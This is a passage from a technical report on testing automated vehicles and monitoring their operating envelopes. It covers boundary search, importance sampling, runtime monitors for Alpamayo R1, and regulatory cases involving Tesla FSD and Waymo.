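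But the same arithmetic can leave people underprotected if they are at risk only in rare situations. Suppose that a car meets 20 signals per hour and one stopped school bus per 100 hours, and that each class may cause one death per billion hours. That allows one death per 20 billion signal stops and one per 10 million school-bus encounters. Both classes could pass even if a child getting off a bus faced 2,000 times as much risk per encounter as someone crossing at a signal. Koopman and Widen expect the public to reject this pattern of risk.

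The total risk allowed by a limit on each class also depends on how the developer defines the classes. If each of ten classes may cause one death per billion hours, the total can reach ten. Splitting every class in two would double the allowed total without any change in the car. Merging classes can hide a dangerous situation in a larger, safer group.

A combined rule avoids the worst of both. If q is the expected harm per encounter in a class and λ is the number of encounters per hour, the developer would require

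q ≤ q_max for every class, and Σ λ × q ≤ R

where R is the limit on total harm per hour. The value of q_max can differ between classes. It could be strict for school buses, where the people at risk are children, and lenient for falling trees, where no practical design would help. For continuous driving, such as lane keeping, the developer would use harm per hour spent in the class. Test data can show whether a car meets these limits, but choosing them means deciding how much risk each group of road users should bear.

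The existing Alpamayo logs could supply part of the input. Using a single definition of failure, Priyadershi and Frtunikj could count failures and severe failures for each of the 56 combinations of seven classes and eight perturbations. Many counts would be tiny. Divided evenly among the eight perturbations, the 71 high-severity signal stops come to about nine each and the 13 lane-keeping cases to fewer than two, so estimates for combinations with few cases would need partial pooling.

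## Finding the boundary when several conditions vary at once

A driving model may cope with fog and with a close cut-in but still fail when another car cuts in close in fog, because both conditions use up the same safety margin. Suppose a car merges into the lane ahead while travelling 10 metres per second slower than the automated car. The automated car keeps its speed until it detects the other car, then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It closes 10 metres for every second of delay and another 10 metres while braking, so it avoids a collision only if

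gap ≥ 10 × delay + 10

with the gap in metres and the delay in seconds. In this example, fog lengthens the delay from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

| Conditions | Delay (s) | Gap (m) | Gap needed (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, ordinary cut-in | 0.5 | 30 | 15 | No collision |
| Fog, ordinary cut-in | 1.5 | 30 | 25 | No collision |
| Clear, close cut-in | 0.5 | 18 | 15 | No collision |
| Fog, close cut-in | 1.5 | 18 | 25 | Collision |

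A tester who varied one condition at a time would find that the car tolerates delays of up to 2 seconds at a gap of 30 metres, and gaps down to 15 metres at a delay of 0.5 seconds. Yet half of the combinations within those limits end in a collision. Adding more stresses reduces the safe share further. If each of n stresses could use up the whole margin alone and their effects add up, only 1/n! of the combinations within the separate limits are safe, or one in six for three stresses and one in 720 for six (own arithmetic).

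Stresses can also offset each other. Darkening an image to 0.4 times its brightness and then brightening it by a factor of 1.6 gives 0.64, which is closer to the original than either change alone.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj perturbed the images one way at a time, so the onset thresholds for Alpamayo R1 don't cover combinations such as fog at night. Their four noise levels, two fog densities and two brightness changes give 20 pairs that combine two types of perturbation. At the speed of the original tests, running all 1,996 clips under every pair would take about 90 hours on one processor (own arithmetic).

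Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. Six variables with ten levels each make a million combinations. Each closed-loop run took about five minutes in *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023), and at that rate a million runs would take about nine and a half years on one machine. Testers therefore need a way to choose which combinations to run.

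### Predicting the results between tests

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts the result at an untested point from the results at tested points. A function called the kernel determines how strongly two points are related. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2)

which is 1 for identical conditions and falls towards zero as they become more different. For a simple version of the method, the tester scores each pass as +1 and each collision as −1. If K holds the kernel values between all tested points, k* those between the new point and the tested ones, and y the scores, the predicted score m and its variance v are

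m = k*ᵀ K⁻¹ y and v = 1 − k*ᵀ K⁻¹ k*

The probability of a pass is then Φ(m / √(1 + v)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose the tester has run the four cut-ins in the table above and counts a difference of 1 second or 12 metres as one unit. The next table shows the predictions for four untested combinations (own calculations).

| Delay (s) | Gap (m) | Predicted chance of a pass | After the next run |
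|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30 | 86% | 86% |
| 1.0 | 24 | 72% | 39% |
| 1.0 | 18 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 24 | 50% | Tested: collision |

The tester learns most by running a combination whose result is hard to predict. Two combinations have a 50% predicted chance of avoiding a collision, and the tester picks the one with a 1.5-second delay and a 24-metre gap. The car needs 25 metres, so it collides. When the tester adds this result and recalculates, the predicted chance for a 1.0-second delay and the same gap drops from 72% to 39%. That prediction is now less accurate, because the car would avoid a collision there with 4 metres to spare. Five runs are too few to draw a boundary, so the tester would next run the combination that is still at 50%.

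Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, applied a fuller version of this method to a simulated car approaching the end of a traffic jam on a bend. They varied the car's speed (40 to 70 km/h), the speed of the last vehicle in the jam (5 to 20 km/h) and the width of the car's radar beam (10 to 25 degrees). They drew sets of 100 and 1,000 runs, either at random or by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the runs evenly over the range of each variable. They held back a tenth of each set to check the predictions.

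With 100 random runs, the model predicted all ten held-back results correctly. With 100 Latin hypercube runs, it predicted nine correctly, and the tenth lay on the predicted boundary. Ten results are too few to measure accuracy well, since even ten correct predictions are compatible with an error rate of up to 26% (own arithmetic). The distance between the two boundary estimates is more informative. It fell from as much as 4.5 with 100 runs each to 1.25 with 1,000, although this measure mixes kilometres per hour with degrees. Batsch and colleagues concluded that Latin hypercube sampling works slightly better for small sets, but they compared only one set of each kind.

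They chose all their runs in advance and left adaptive selection to future work. An earlier study they cite selected tests adaptively for an underwater vehicle.

A Gaussian process with this kind of kernel assumes that similar conditions lead to similar results. A neural network may misread a scene only when the sun is at a particular angle. If runs at nearby angles on both sides passed, the Gaussian process will predict a pass at that angle too, with high confidence. Testers can guard against this by choosing some of their runs at random, including where the predictions look certain. Computing time also grows with the cube of the number of runs, so ten times as many runs take about 1,000 times as long to process.

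Errors in the simulator matter most near the boundary. If the simulated car brakes at 5 metres per second squared but the real one manages only 4 on a wet road, it needs another 2.5 metres in every cut-in. A run that passed with 2 metres to spare would be a collision on the road. Batsch and colleagues treated their simulator as accurate and say that physical tests must follow. The predicted boundary is a good place to start those tests.

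### Varying the scenario and the component's errors together

Whether a car has an accident can depend on the combination of the traffic situation and a mistake by one of its components. An obstacle detector that misclassifies an animal as a pedestrian may do no harm if the car stops for both. Sharifi and colleagues developed MLCSHE, a search method that varies the scenario and the output of a learned component at the same time.

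The search method was tested on Pylot, an open-source driving system with a separate obstacle detector, in the CARLA simulator. The search varied scenario features such as road shape, weather and pedestrian density. It also replaced the detector's output with invented obstacles, each described by 11 parameters for its type, timing and position in the image. A run counted as unsafe if the car came within 1.5 metres of the vehicle ahead.

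MLCSHE keeps one population of scenarios and another of detector outputs. It pairs members of the two populations, simulates the pairs, and breeds the next generation mainly from members whose pairs came closest to the boundary. This splits one large search into two smaller ones that still depend on each other.

The boundary is defined by a probability because two nearly identical runs can end differently. Pedestrians in CARLA move at random, and a learned component can add further irregularities. The tester sets a threshold, such as 5%, and searches for points around which about that share of runs is unsafe. Each point's score is the larger of the differences between the threshold and the two ends of a 95% confidence interval for the share of unsafe runs nearby.

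If 2 of 20 nearby runs are unsafe, the interval is 3% to 30% and the largest difference is 25 percentage points. If 20 of 200 are unsafe, the interval narrows to 7% to 15% and the largest difference falls to 10 points (own arithmetic). The search therefore favors points with more evidence, but 200 runs at five minutes each take nearly 17 hours. The interval may also be too narrow, because it assumes that runs are independent, while the search chooses new runs based on earlier ones.

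Given the same number of simulations, MLCSHE found significantly more distinct boundary regions than a random search or a standard genetic algorithm, and found them faster. The comparison took over 1,800 hours of computing.

Sharifi and colleagues point out that a boundary measured for one trained component is no longer valid once developers retrain that component. MLCSHE generates artificial detector outputs, so its boundary can apply to any detector in the same system. The boundary still depends on the rest of the system, so a new planner would require a new search. It also doesn't show how often a real detector makes the dangerous mistakes. Each artificial obstacle moves smoothly across the image, so it poorly imitates a detection that flickers on and off.

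A tester could vary Alpamayo R1's planned path, rather than an obstacle detector's output, because the model has no separate detector. This would show which planning errors are dangerous in which scenarios. The boundary between safe and dangerous errors would remain valid after the model was retrained, provided that the controller and the vehicle stayed the same.

### Looking for a region that the car does not leave

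Finding points on a boundary does not show that everything on one side of it is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems with Scenario Sampling* (Weng, Capito and colleagues, 2021) looks for a forward invariant set, a set of states that the car never leaves once inside. A state might consist of the car's speed, the speed of the vehicle ahead and the gap between them. If the set contains no collisions, a car that starts inside it stays safe. The tester has to check for collisions separately, because a car also never leaves the set of states from which a crash is inevitable.

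To check a proposed set, the tester picks N starting states at random and simulates each one. If every run stays inside and

N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

the tester can claim with confidence 1 − β that at most a fraction ε of the states lead out of the set. For 99% confidence and ε = 0.001, this takes 4,603 runs. The formula is the exact form of the rule of three.

The guarantee covers only one time step. If a step lasted 0.1 seconds and each step carried an independent 0.1% chance of leaving the set, the car would have a 9.5% chance of leaving within 10 seconds (own arithmetic). Testers can simulate longer runs, which makes failures easier to find, but Weng and colleagues have not shown that longer runs strengthen the guarantee.

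The number of runs in the formula does not depend on the number of variables, but when there are many variables, a small fraction of the space can span a wide range of each one. A dangerous region that covers 30% of the range of each of six variables fills only 0.07% of the whole space, so a set could meet the 0.1% limit and still contain that region.

The guarantee also requires independent random starting states, a simulator that can start from any state, and disturbances of limited size. The tester has to specify how other road users may behave. In one example, Weng and colleagues did not allow the vehicle behind to accelerate, because two other drivers trying to cause a crash would leave no safe set.

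Their algorithm can also search for a set when nobody has proposed one, by removing states that lead to failure and adding newly reached ones. They applied it to two of CARLA's built-in drivers, one cautious and one aggressive, each following another vehicle. The search took 18 minutes of simulated driving for the aggressive driver and 29 for the cautious one. As expected, the cautious driver's safe set contained the aggressive driver's. Both searches used looser settings, ε = 0.01 and 90% confidence.

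Another of their examples shows why the conditions must vary together. They compared a car that always brakes at 10 metres per second squared with one that follows a standard traffic model and brakes more gently. The hard-braking car had the larger safe set by volume with respect to the vehicle ahead (1,149 against 1,055), but the smaller one with respect to the vehicle behind (949 against 1,124). A tester who simulated only the vehicle ahead would have preferred the hard-braking car.

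The search takes much more work with every added variable. The CARLA test divides its three variables into about 1,700 cells. Three more variables, each split into eight, would raise that to about 890,000 (own arithmetic). A retrained model would also need a new search, because a state that was safe with the old model may not be safe with the new one.

### Searching for likely failures

When failures are very rare, a tester can run dangerous conditions more often than they occur on the road and correct for this afterwards. This is importance sampling. If conditions x have probability p(x) on the road and q(x) in the test, each failure counts with the weight p(x) / q(x), and

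estimated road failure rate = (1/N) × Σ p(x) / q(x), summed over the failed runs

In this hypothetical test of 1,000 runs, a search program has concentrated on extreme encounters.

| Encounter | Share on the road | Test runs | Failures | Weight | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 98.99% | 50 | 0 | 19.8 | 0 |
| Hard | 1% | 150 | 3 | 0.067 | 0.20 |
| Extreme | 0.01% | 800 | 720 | 0.000125 | 0.09 |

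The car failed in 72.3% of the test runs, but its estimated failure rate on the road is 0.029%. The three failures in hard encounters add more to that estimate than the 720 in extreme ones.

Even the corrected figure is unreliable here, because fifty mild encounters without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 5.8%, and mild encounters make up nearly all driving. The overall failure rate could therefore be about 200 times the estimate. A test meant to estimate the failure rate on the road also needs many mild encounters.

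Sampling that suits the problem can greatly reduce evaluation time. Batsch and colleagues cite studies that cut it by a factor of up to 100,000 for car following and 20,000 for lane changes. They also warn that testers often take the probabilities from accident databases or recordings of ordinary driving, which may leave out scenarios that arise only because of the automation.

Adaptive stress testing (AST) concentrates on finding failures. It uses reinforcement learning to train a program to cause collisions by disturbing the car's sensor readings, with higher rewards for more probable disturbances. Diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS) repeatedly trains a generative model on the disturbances that brought the car closest to a collision, then samples new disturbances from the model for the next round.

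*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tried both methods on a commercial planner for automated trucks. Torc Robotics, which develops such trucks, supported the study and employs three of its authors. In the simulation, a vehicle cut in ahead of the truck while the search program added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The standard deviation of the lengthwise error was 1 metre plus 2% of the distance, which gives 2 metres at a distance of 50 metres.

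| Method | Runs | Failure rate | Mean squared impact speed | Equivalent speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | 164.75 | 46 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | 115.21 | 39 |

We calculated the last column for this report, assuming that the study measured speed in metres per second. Squared speed reflects the energy of a collision but leaves out the vehicles' masses, which also affect injuries.

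A simple driving model common in academic research failed in 40.1% of random runs. The commercial planner's zero failures in 2,000 runs put its failure rate under this noise at no more than 0.15%, so AST's 94.6% reflects how well the search finds failures rather than how dangerous the planner is on the road. The published log probabilities of the errors support this, averaging −2,870 for AST and −1,491 for DiFS. If these are natural logarithms, a typical AST sequence is less probable than a typical DiFS sequence by a factor of about 10⁶⁰⁰, although runs of different lengths aren't strictly comparable. Converting either failure rate into a rate on the road would also require the probability that the search produced each sequence.

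The DiFS results are more useful to engineers because the errors are more plausible and more varied. The 300 DiFS runs included nine collisions and ten near misses. In four of the collisions, the truck would at some point have had to brake harder than its physical limit of 7 metres per second squared. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

Warner and colleagues then looked for patterns in 300 AST failures. They used principal component analysis to reduce many measurements to a few combinations that capture most of the variation, and grouping the failures by these combinations produced three clusters. They converted each cluster back into a typical sequence of errors, and these sequences caused collisions in every scenario they tested. An engineer can replay the sequences after changing the planner.

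The clusters are weaker evidence of three separate causes, because the grouping method, K-means, returns as many clusters as the analyst requests. The first three components also captured only 40% of the variation in lengthwise errors, and AST tends to find many versions of the same failure. Some of the pattern comes from the search, since the AST program first added errors to the right even though only errors to the left were necessary for a collision.

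Warner and colleagues took their error sizes from a specification that the sensors must meet, not from measurements. They argue that a car whose sensors meet the specification should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This doesn't necessarily follow for lasting errors. If the errors at each step are independent, as the noise model assumes, the chance that 20 in a row are all more than one standard deviation to the left is about 1 in 10¹⁶. A badly aligned sensor could produce such a sequence all day while keeping every error within the normal range.

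### Operating domains built from data

Correcting a test result requires knowing how often each combination of conditions occurs on the road. For six variables with ten levels each, a complete table would need 999,999 separate probabilities. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) proposes specifying only how often each level occurs, which takes 54 probabilities here, and adding simple functions for the dependencies between variables. An algorithm then calculates the rest of the table. The paper's main example is automatic train operation.

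Dependence between conditions can greatly change how often they coincide. If there is fog 2% of the time and darkness 30% of the time, they coincide 0.6% of the time if they are independent, but 2% of the time if fog forms only in the dark. In that second case, a tester who assumed independence would underestimate the risk from the combination by a factor of more than three.

Wiesbrock uses the completed model to draw representative test cases, reweight existing results and calculate how many tests are needed. To show that a failure rate is below 1% when it is really 0.5%, with a 5% chance of error in either direction, a tester needs about 3,100 cases (own calculation from the paper's formula). Reweighting works best if all situations in a class have the same failure rate, but Wiesbrock concedes that testers can hardly ever divide the domain finely enough to ensure this. If a "fog" class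 covers both haze and dense fog, and most of the tests took place in haze, the weighted result will be too optimistic even if the frequency of fog is exactly right.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the boundaries of the domain itself from recorded conditions. They place a bell-shaped function on each recorded point, with a value of 1 at the point that falls towards zero with distance. If αᵢ is the value of the function for point i at some new condition x, the combined value is

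α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x))

and x belongs to the domain if α(x) reaches a set threshold. Two nearby points with values of 0.6 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

Christensen and colleagues tested this method on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true domains they knew, using 622,110 and 385,925 recorded states. More than 99% of the test points it accepted were inside the true domain. But at their chosen thresholds, it accepted only 59% and 46% of the test points inside the true domain, because the recordings did not cover large parts of it.

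A domain built this way shows where a system has operated, but not whether it operated safely. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the domain includes unsafe conditions that appear in the recordings and excludes safe ones that don't. Waymo's cars have met many stopped school buses, so a domain built from their logs would probably include such encounters, even though some of the cars illegally passed the buses. Wiesbrock's probabilities have the same limitation. They describe how often a situation occurs, and only test results can show how the car handles it.

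Knowing which conditions the data covers still helps to interpret those results. A good score in fog means little if all the fog recordings come from empty motorways, and a map of the recorded conditions would show that gap. Retraining changes which of the mapped conditions the model can handle, while the map itself stays the same.

Testers could also combine the two kinds of evidence, because the kernel method lets them specify points that must lie outside the domain. In one of the aircraft tests, the method wrongly included 4.2% of the points in a region it should have excluded. This fell to 0.55% when the researchers marked recorded states from that region as forbidden. A driving developer could mark the failures found by AST or MLCSHE in the same way. This would remove the areas around known failures, but a dangerous combination that no search had found would stay in the domain if the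 recordings covered it.

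## Detecting when the vehicle is leaving its envelope

A noise limit found in testing is useful on the road only if the car can detect that it is approaching the limit. Priyadershi and Frtunikj added the noise themselves, so they knew its level in every clip. A car has to estimate the level, for example from parts of the image that should be uniform, such as clear sky.

Because the car's noise estimates contain errors, the developer has to set the working limit below the tested one. Suppose a scenario class has an onset threshold of 50 and the estimates have a standard error of 8. To react 95% of the time when the true level is 50, the car has to react to any estimate above about 37. It will then also react about 20% of the time when the true level is 30 (own arithmetic).

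The car also needs enough distance to slow down before it leaves its envelope. Dense fog in the Alpamayo tests corresponds to about 100 metres of visibility. A car that takes 1 second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 105 metres to stop from 100 km/h, so 100 km/h is too fast for that fog. From 80 km/h it needs 72 metres. Slowing gently from 100 to 80 km/h, at 2 metres per second squared, takes about 70 metres, so the car has to detect the thickening fog at least 70 metres before it becomes dense.

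If each scenario class has its own limit, the car must also identify which class it is in. Fog that hides a traffic light could lead the software to treat a signal stop as lane keeping. The software would then apply the wrong noise limit and respond as if failures were likely to be mild, in a situation where severe failures are more common. A map of signal locations would help prevent this.

### Checks of declared conditions

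A runtime monitor is software that checks, while a system operates, whether the system can still be relied on. The most direct kind compares current conditions with the declared ODD. This is easy for speed, location and time of day, but the monitor usually has to recognise road markings, surface damage and fog from camera images.

Ünal and colleagues tested whether general-purpose vision-language models could recognise such conditions without special training. They used 2,320 images, ten for each of their 232 concepts. GPT-4o identified 40% of the concepts when it had to choose from one long list. Splitting the task among five specialised prompts, with instructions to reason step by step, raised this to 73%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reached 73%, while Molmo, a smaller open model, reached 45%.

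Ünal and colleagues consider 73% too low for a monitor that works alone in a car, because a missed condition could let the system engage where it is unsafe. They see more promise in checking routes before a trip, when people can correct mistakes. The images mostly showed daytime scenes and displayed each concept clearly, so results at night or in fog could be worse. Newer models may do better than the four they tested, which all date from 2024 or 2025.

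The main test couldn't measure false alarms because each image had only one labelled concept. A second test used street scenes with simpler categories. GPT-4o found 92% of the labelled elements, and 82% of its detections were correct. Gemini found 98%, but only 71% of its detections were correct. A false detection can make the car stop needlessly, which is dangerous in dense traffic.

One prompt told the model to identify the type of road first and then look only for concepts that fit that type. Recall, the share of concepts found, fell from 40% to 22% because mistakes in the first step carried over to the second. If a car's envelope has a separate limit for each scenario class, the car could fail in the same way, by misidentifying the class and then applying the wrong limit.

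### Monitors learned from failures

Even a perfect check of declared conditions would miss failures inside the ODD. Torfah and colleagues instead train a monitor to predict from a sequence of observations whether a system is about to leave its safe conditions (*Learning Monitorable Operational Design Domains for Assured Autonomy*, 2022). Their "ODD" is therefore closer to an operating envelope.

To build a monitor that detects when a car is leaving its envelope, a tester could simulate many drives and record what the car could observe during each one and the outcome. A classifier then learns which observations tend to precede a failure. The tester searches for drives that the classifier wrongly labels safe, adds them to the training data and retrains the classifier.

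The monitor can use only what the car can observe. In the earlier cut-in example, the car needed a gap of 10 metres plus 10 metres for every second of detection delay. The car can measure the gap but can't predict the delay in detecting the next vehicle. If the delay in fog varies between 1.0 and 1.5 seconds, the safe gap varies between 20 and 25 metres. A monitor that allows for the longest delay has to require 25 metres whenever there is fog, so it will reject some situations that would have been safe.

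A learned monitor can also miss dangers that the simulator reproduces badly or that the search never found. Developers have to test it again, as they do a measured boundary, whenever they retrain the driving model.

### Checks on the model itself

Other monitors use the driving model's inputs, internal values or outputs. One method uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct familiar images. A large reconstruction error suggests that the current image is unlike the training data. Another method compares the driving model's internal values with those recorded during training. Outsiders could only approximate either method for Alpamayo R1, because NVIDIA has not released all the training data.

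A model can cope with some unfamiliar images, so Dario and colleagues treat detecting unfamiliar images as, at best, a rough guide to the model's errors. They prefer to judge monitors by how well they predict those errors. A model's confidence score isn't a reliable guide either, since neural networks are often overconfident when wrong. Researchers designed most of these monitoring methods for image classifiers and have adapted few of them even to object detection, which is simpler than planning a path.

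Consistency checks detect results that change without good reason, such as a detected pedestrian who vanishes in the next frame. For Alpamayo R1, a developer could generate several paths from the same images and measure how far apart they are. A wide spread might mean that the model is uncertain, or that the car is at a junction where turning and driving straight on are both reasonable.

### The explanation-change alarm

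Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested a consistency check based on Alpamayo R1's written explanations. The check raises an alarm if the explanation for the perturbed images differs from the one for the clean images. A plan counts as unsafe if it deviates from the clean plan by more than 5 metres in total, although a constant speed difference of 0.6 km/h is enough to exceed that threshold.

The table shows their results. The last column, calculated for this report, assumes that only 1% of plans are unsafe.

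| Perturbation | Unsafe plans in the test | Unsafe plans caught | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms in the test | Correct alarms if 1% are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, σ = 10 | 18.8% | 78.7% | 4.1% | 82% | 16% |
| Noise, σ = 30 | 48.5% | 60.1% | 11.3% | 83% | 5% |
| Noise, σ = 50 | 61.0% | 62.4% | 18.9% | 84% | 3% |
| Noise, σ = 70 | 70.6% | 63.3% | 27.1% | 85% | 2% |
| Darkening | 51.7% | 63.5% | 12.8% | 84% | 5% |
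| Brightening | 34.7% | 72.8% | 10.2% | 79% | 7% |
| Light fog | 18.1% | 76.5% | 3.7% | 82% | 17% |
| Dense fog | 47.3% | 60.0% | 10.2% | 84% | 6% |

The false-alarm rate, the share of safe plans that set off the alarm, is more than six times as high at σ = 70 as at σ = 10. Yet a slightly larger share of alarms is correct at σ = 70, because 70.6% of the plans in that test were unsafe, so even alarms raised at random would have been right 70.6% of the time.

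Unsafe moments should be much rarer in ordinary driving. If 100 of 10,000 plans were unsafe, an alarm with the σ = 10 rates would catch 79 of them and also go off for 406 of the 9,900 safe plans, so only 16% of its alarms would be correct. With the σ = 70 rates, it would give 63 correct alarms and 2,683 false ones. A car that checked once per second would have about 150 false alarms per hour at the σ = 10 rates and nearly 1,000 at the σ = 70 rates.

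Even these figures may be too favourable, because they count every deviation above 5 metres as unsafe. At σ = 10, the explanation changed in 18.1% of all plans. If only 1% of plans under that noise were truly dangerous, at most 5.5% of the alarms could be correct (own arithmetic).

If successive results were independent, requiring three alarms in a row would cut the false-alarm rate at σ = 10 from 4.1% to 0.007%, but it would also cut the share of unsafe plans caught from 78.7% to 49%. Successive images of the same fog are similar, however, so false alarms are likely to persist and the benefit would be smaller.

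The alarm also becomes less reliable under strong noise, when it is needed most. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that the part of the model that writes explanations defaults to common phrases when its visual input is poor, while the planned path still changes. This would account for why the explanation often stays the same when the path changes, but they haven't tested the idea.

They don't claim that the alarm could work on the road in this form, because a car in fog has no clean image for comparison. Alpamayo R1 is also too slow, taking 8 to 15 seconds per frame. A car at 100 km/h covers 220 to 420 metres in that time, two to four times the visibility in the dense fog.

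Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose comparing explanations from successive frames instead. This might detect a sudden fog bank, but it would miss an explanation that is wrong in the same way in every frame. They also suggest training a small classifier to predict large deviations from the explanation alone. Once trained, the classifier would not need a clean image, but strong noise would still make the explanation less informative.

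### Tesla's visibility warnings

A US investigation of Tesla shows what can happen when a visibility monitor reacts too late. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a camera-based driver-assistance system that requires an attentive driver. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and added software to detect poor visibility and warn the driver.

NHTSA opened its investigation of Tesla's FSD on 17 October 2024, covering about 2.4 million vehicles. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. By March 2026, the count had risen to nine. In its 2026 summary under the same title, NHTSA concludes that the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further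 crashes in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. The agency has to take this step before it can pursue a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*). NHTSA also planned to examine six more recent incidents. It suspects there are other crashes it doesn't know about, because Tesla said limitations in its data kept the company from identifying them consistently.

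Tesla began work on an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted a report on a fatal crash from November 2023. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

Tesla has been more confident in public. In April 2025, it claimed that "direct photon-counting", a new way of processing camera signals, eliminated the loss of performance in glare. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) quotes a post by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions," and asks whether this matches the system's performance in tests or on the road.

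In its request dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA asks for much of what a tester would need to define an envelope. This includes how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, and how long the software takes to recognise poor visibility, warn the driver and disengage. NHTSA also asks how often the software detects poor visibility correctly, misses it or reports it falsely.

NHTSA also asks about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It asks what Tesla did to reduce false braking in poor visibility and whether this led to more missed detections. NHTSA's documents don't show why Tesla changed the alert, though frequent false alarms give any developer a reason to make warnings less intrusive.

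Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for the question about false braking to 23 September. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) treated the investigation as ongoing, and its timeline included no recall or closure.

Nine crashes can't show how often the warnings fail, because a warning that prevents a crash leaves no crash report. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode but not by visibility, so it won't be able to calculate a crash rate for fog or glare. The counts of correct, missed and false detections would be more informative, if Tesla measured them in realistic conditions.

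### Waymo's flooding recall

Detecting a dangerous condition doesn't help if the car then responds badly. Waymo issued a recall in 2026 because its cars slowed at flooded roads but didn't stop. The slowing suggests the software recognised at least part of the danger. Lower speed gives a car more time to react to a vehicle ahead, but it doesn't make deep water passable.

As an interim remedy, Waymo restricted its cars' operation based on weather and maps. Cars then have less need to judge the depth of water from its surface, which is difficult even for a person. However, they may avoid roads that turn out to be dry, and they can still encounter floods that couldn't be predicted from the weather data or the map.

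### Choosing a response

A car that is about to leave its envelope can slow down, hand over control or stop, and an operator can avoid running it in conditions outside the envelope. Slowing down is usually the least disruptive response. It shortens the stopping distance and gives the model more images before the car reaches a hazard. But it does little if the model fails to recognise a red light even at low speed.

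Handing over control works only if the driver has enough time to respond. Suppose a stationary car comes into view 100 metres ahead in fog. At 100 km/h, braking at 5 metres per second squared takes 77 metres, which leaves 0.8 seconds for the software to detect the problem and the driver to respond. At 60 km/h, they have 4.3 seconds (own arithmetic). The car should therefore slow down and warn the driver when visibility drops, before an obstacle appears.

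The driver must also be paying attention. Digital Trends, citing Tesla's owner's manual, reports that the cabin camera doesn't monitor the driver's attention in poor light or when sunglasses hide the eyes. Drivers are especially likely to wear sunglasses in glare, one of the conditions in the investigation. NHTSA has separately raised concerns that Tesla was promoting FSD to drowsy drivers, although Tesla's manuals require constant attention. A robotaxi has no driver to take over, and remote staff can make mistakes, as one did in Waymo's school-bus case.

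Stopping keeps the car from driving into a hazard, but a car that stops in its lane in fog may be hit from behind. Pulling over is safer if the car can still find the edge of the road. Poor visibility can also affect a whole fleet, so many cars may stop at once and block traffic, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco blackout.

The choice should depend on how severe a failure would be and how likely the alarm is to be correct. In the next table, a severe failure causes 100 units of harm and a mild one causes 10. Slowing down halves the expected harm but adds 0.5 units, for example through rear-end collisions. Stopping prevents the failure but adds 5 units. All these values are assumed for illustration.

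| Chance that the alarm is correct | Failure | Harm if the car continues | Harm if it slows down | Harm if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | Severe | 16 | 8.5 | 5 |
| 16% | Mild | 1.6 | 1.3 | 5 |
| 2% | Severe | 2 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 2% | Mild | 0.2 | 0.6 | 5 |

Stopping is the best response only when the failure would be severe and the alarm is fairly reliable. When the failure would be mild and the alarm is nearly always wrong, the car should keep driving. To make stopping the best response in more cases, a developer has to reduce false alarms or make stopping safer, for example by choosing routes with places to pull over.

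Keeping the car out of a scenario is the best option when failures there are severe and the car can't detect the danger in time. The operator decides before the trip, so the decision doesn't depend on a split-second alarm. However, this approach requires good forecasts and maps, and it reduces service.

When heavy fog is forecast, an operator could send cars running Alpamayo R1 along routes with fewer signals. Avoidance makes more sense for signal stops than for lane keeping, because high-severity deviations are more common at signal stops and a car that misses a red light may have no later chance to correct the mistake. In lane keeping, slowing down may be enough, if closed-loop tests confirm that the car stays in its lane at the lower speed.
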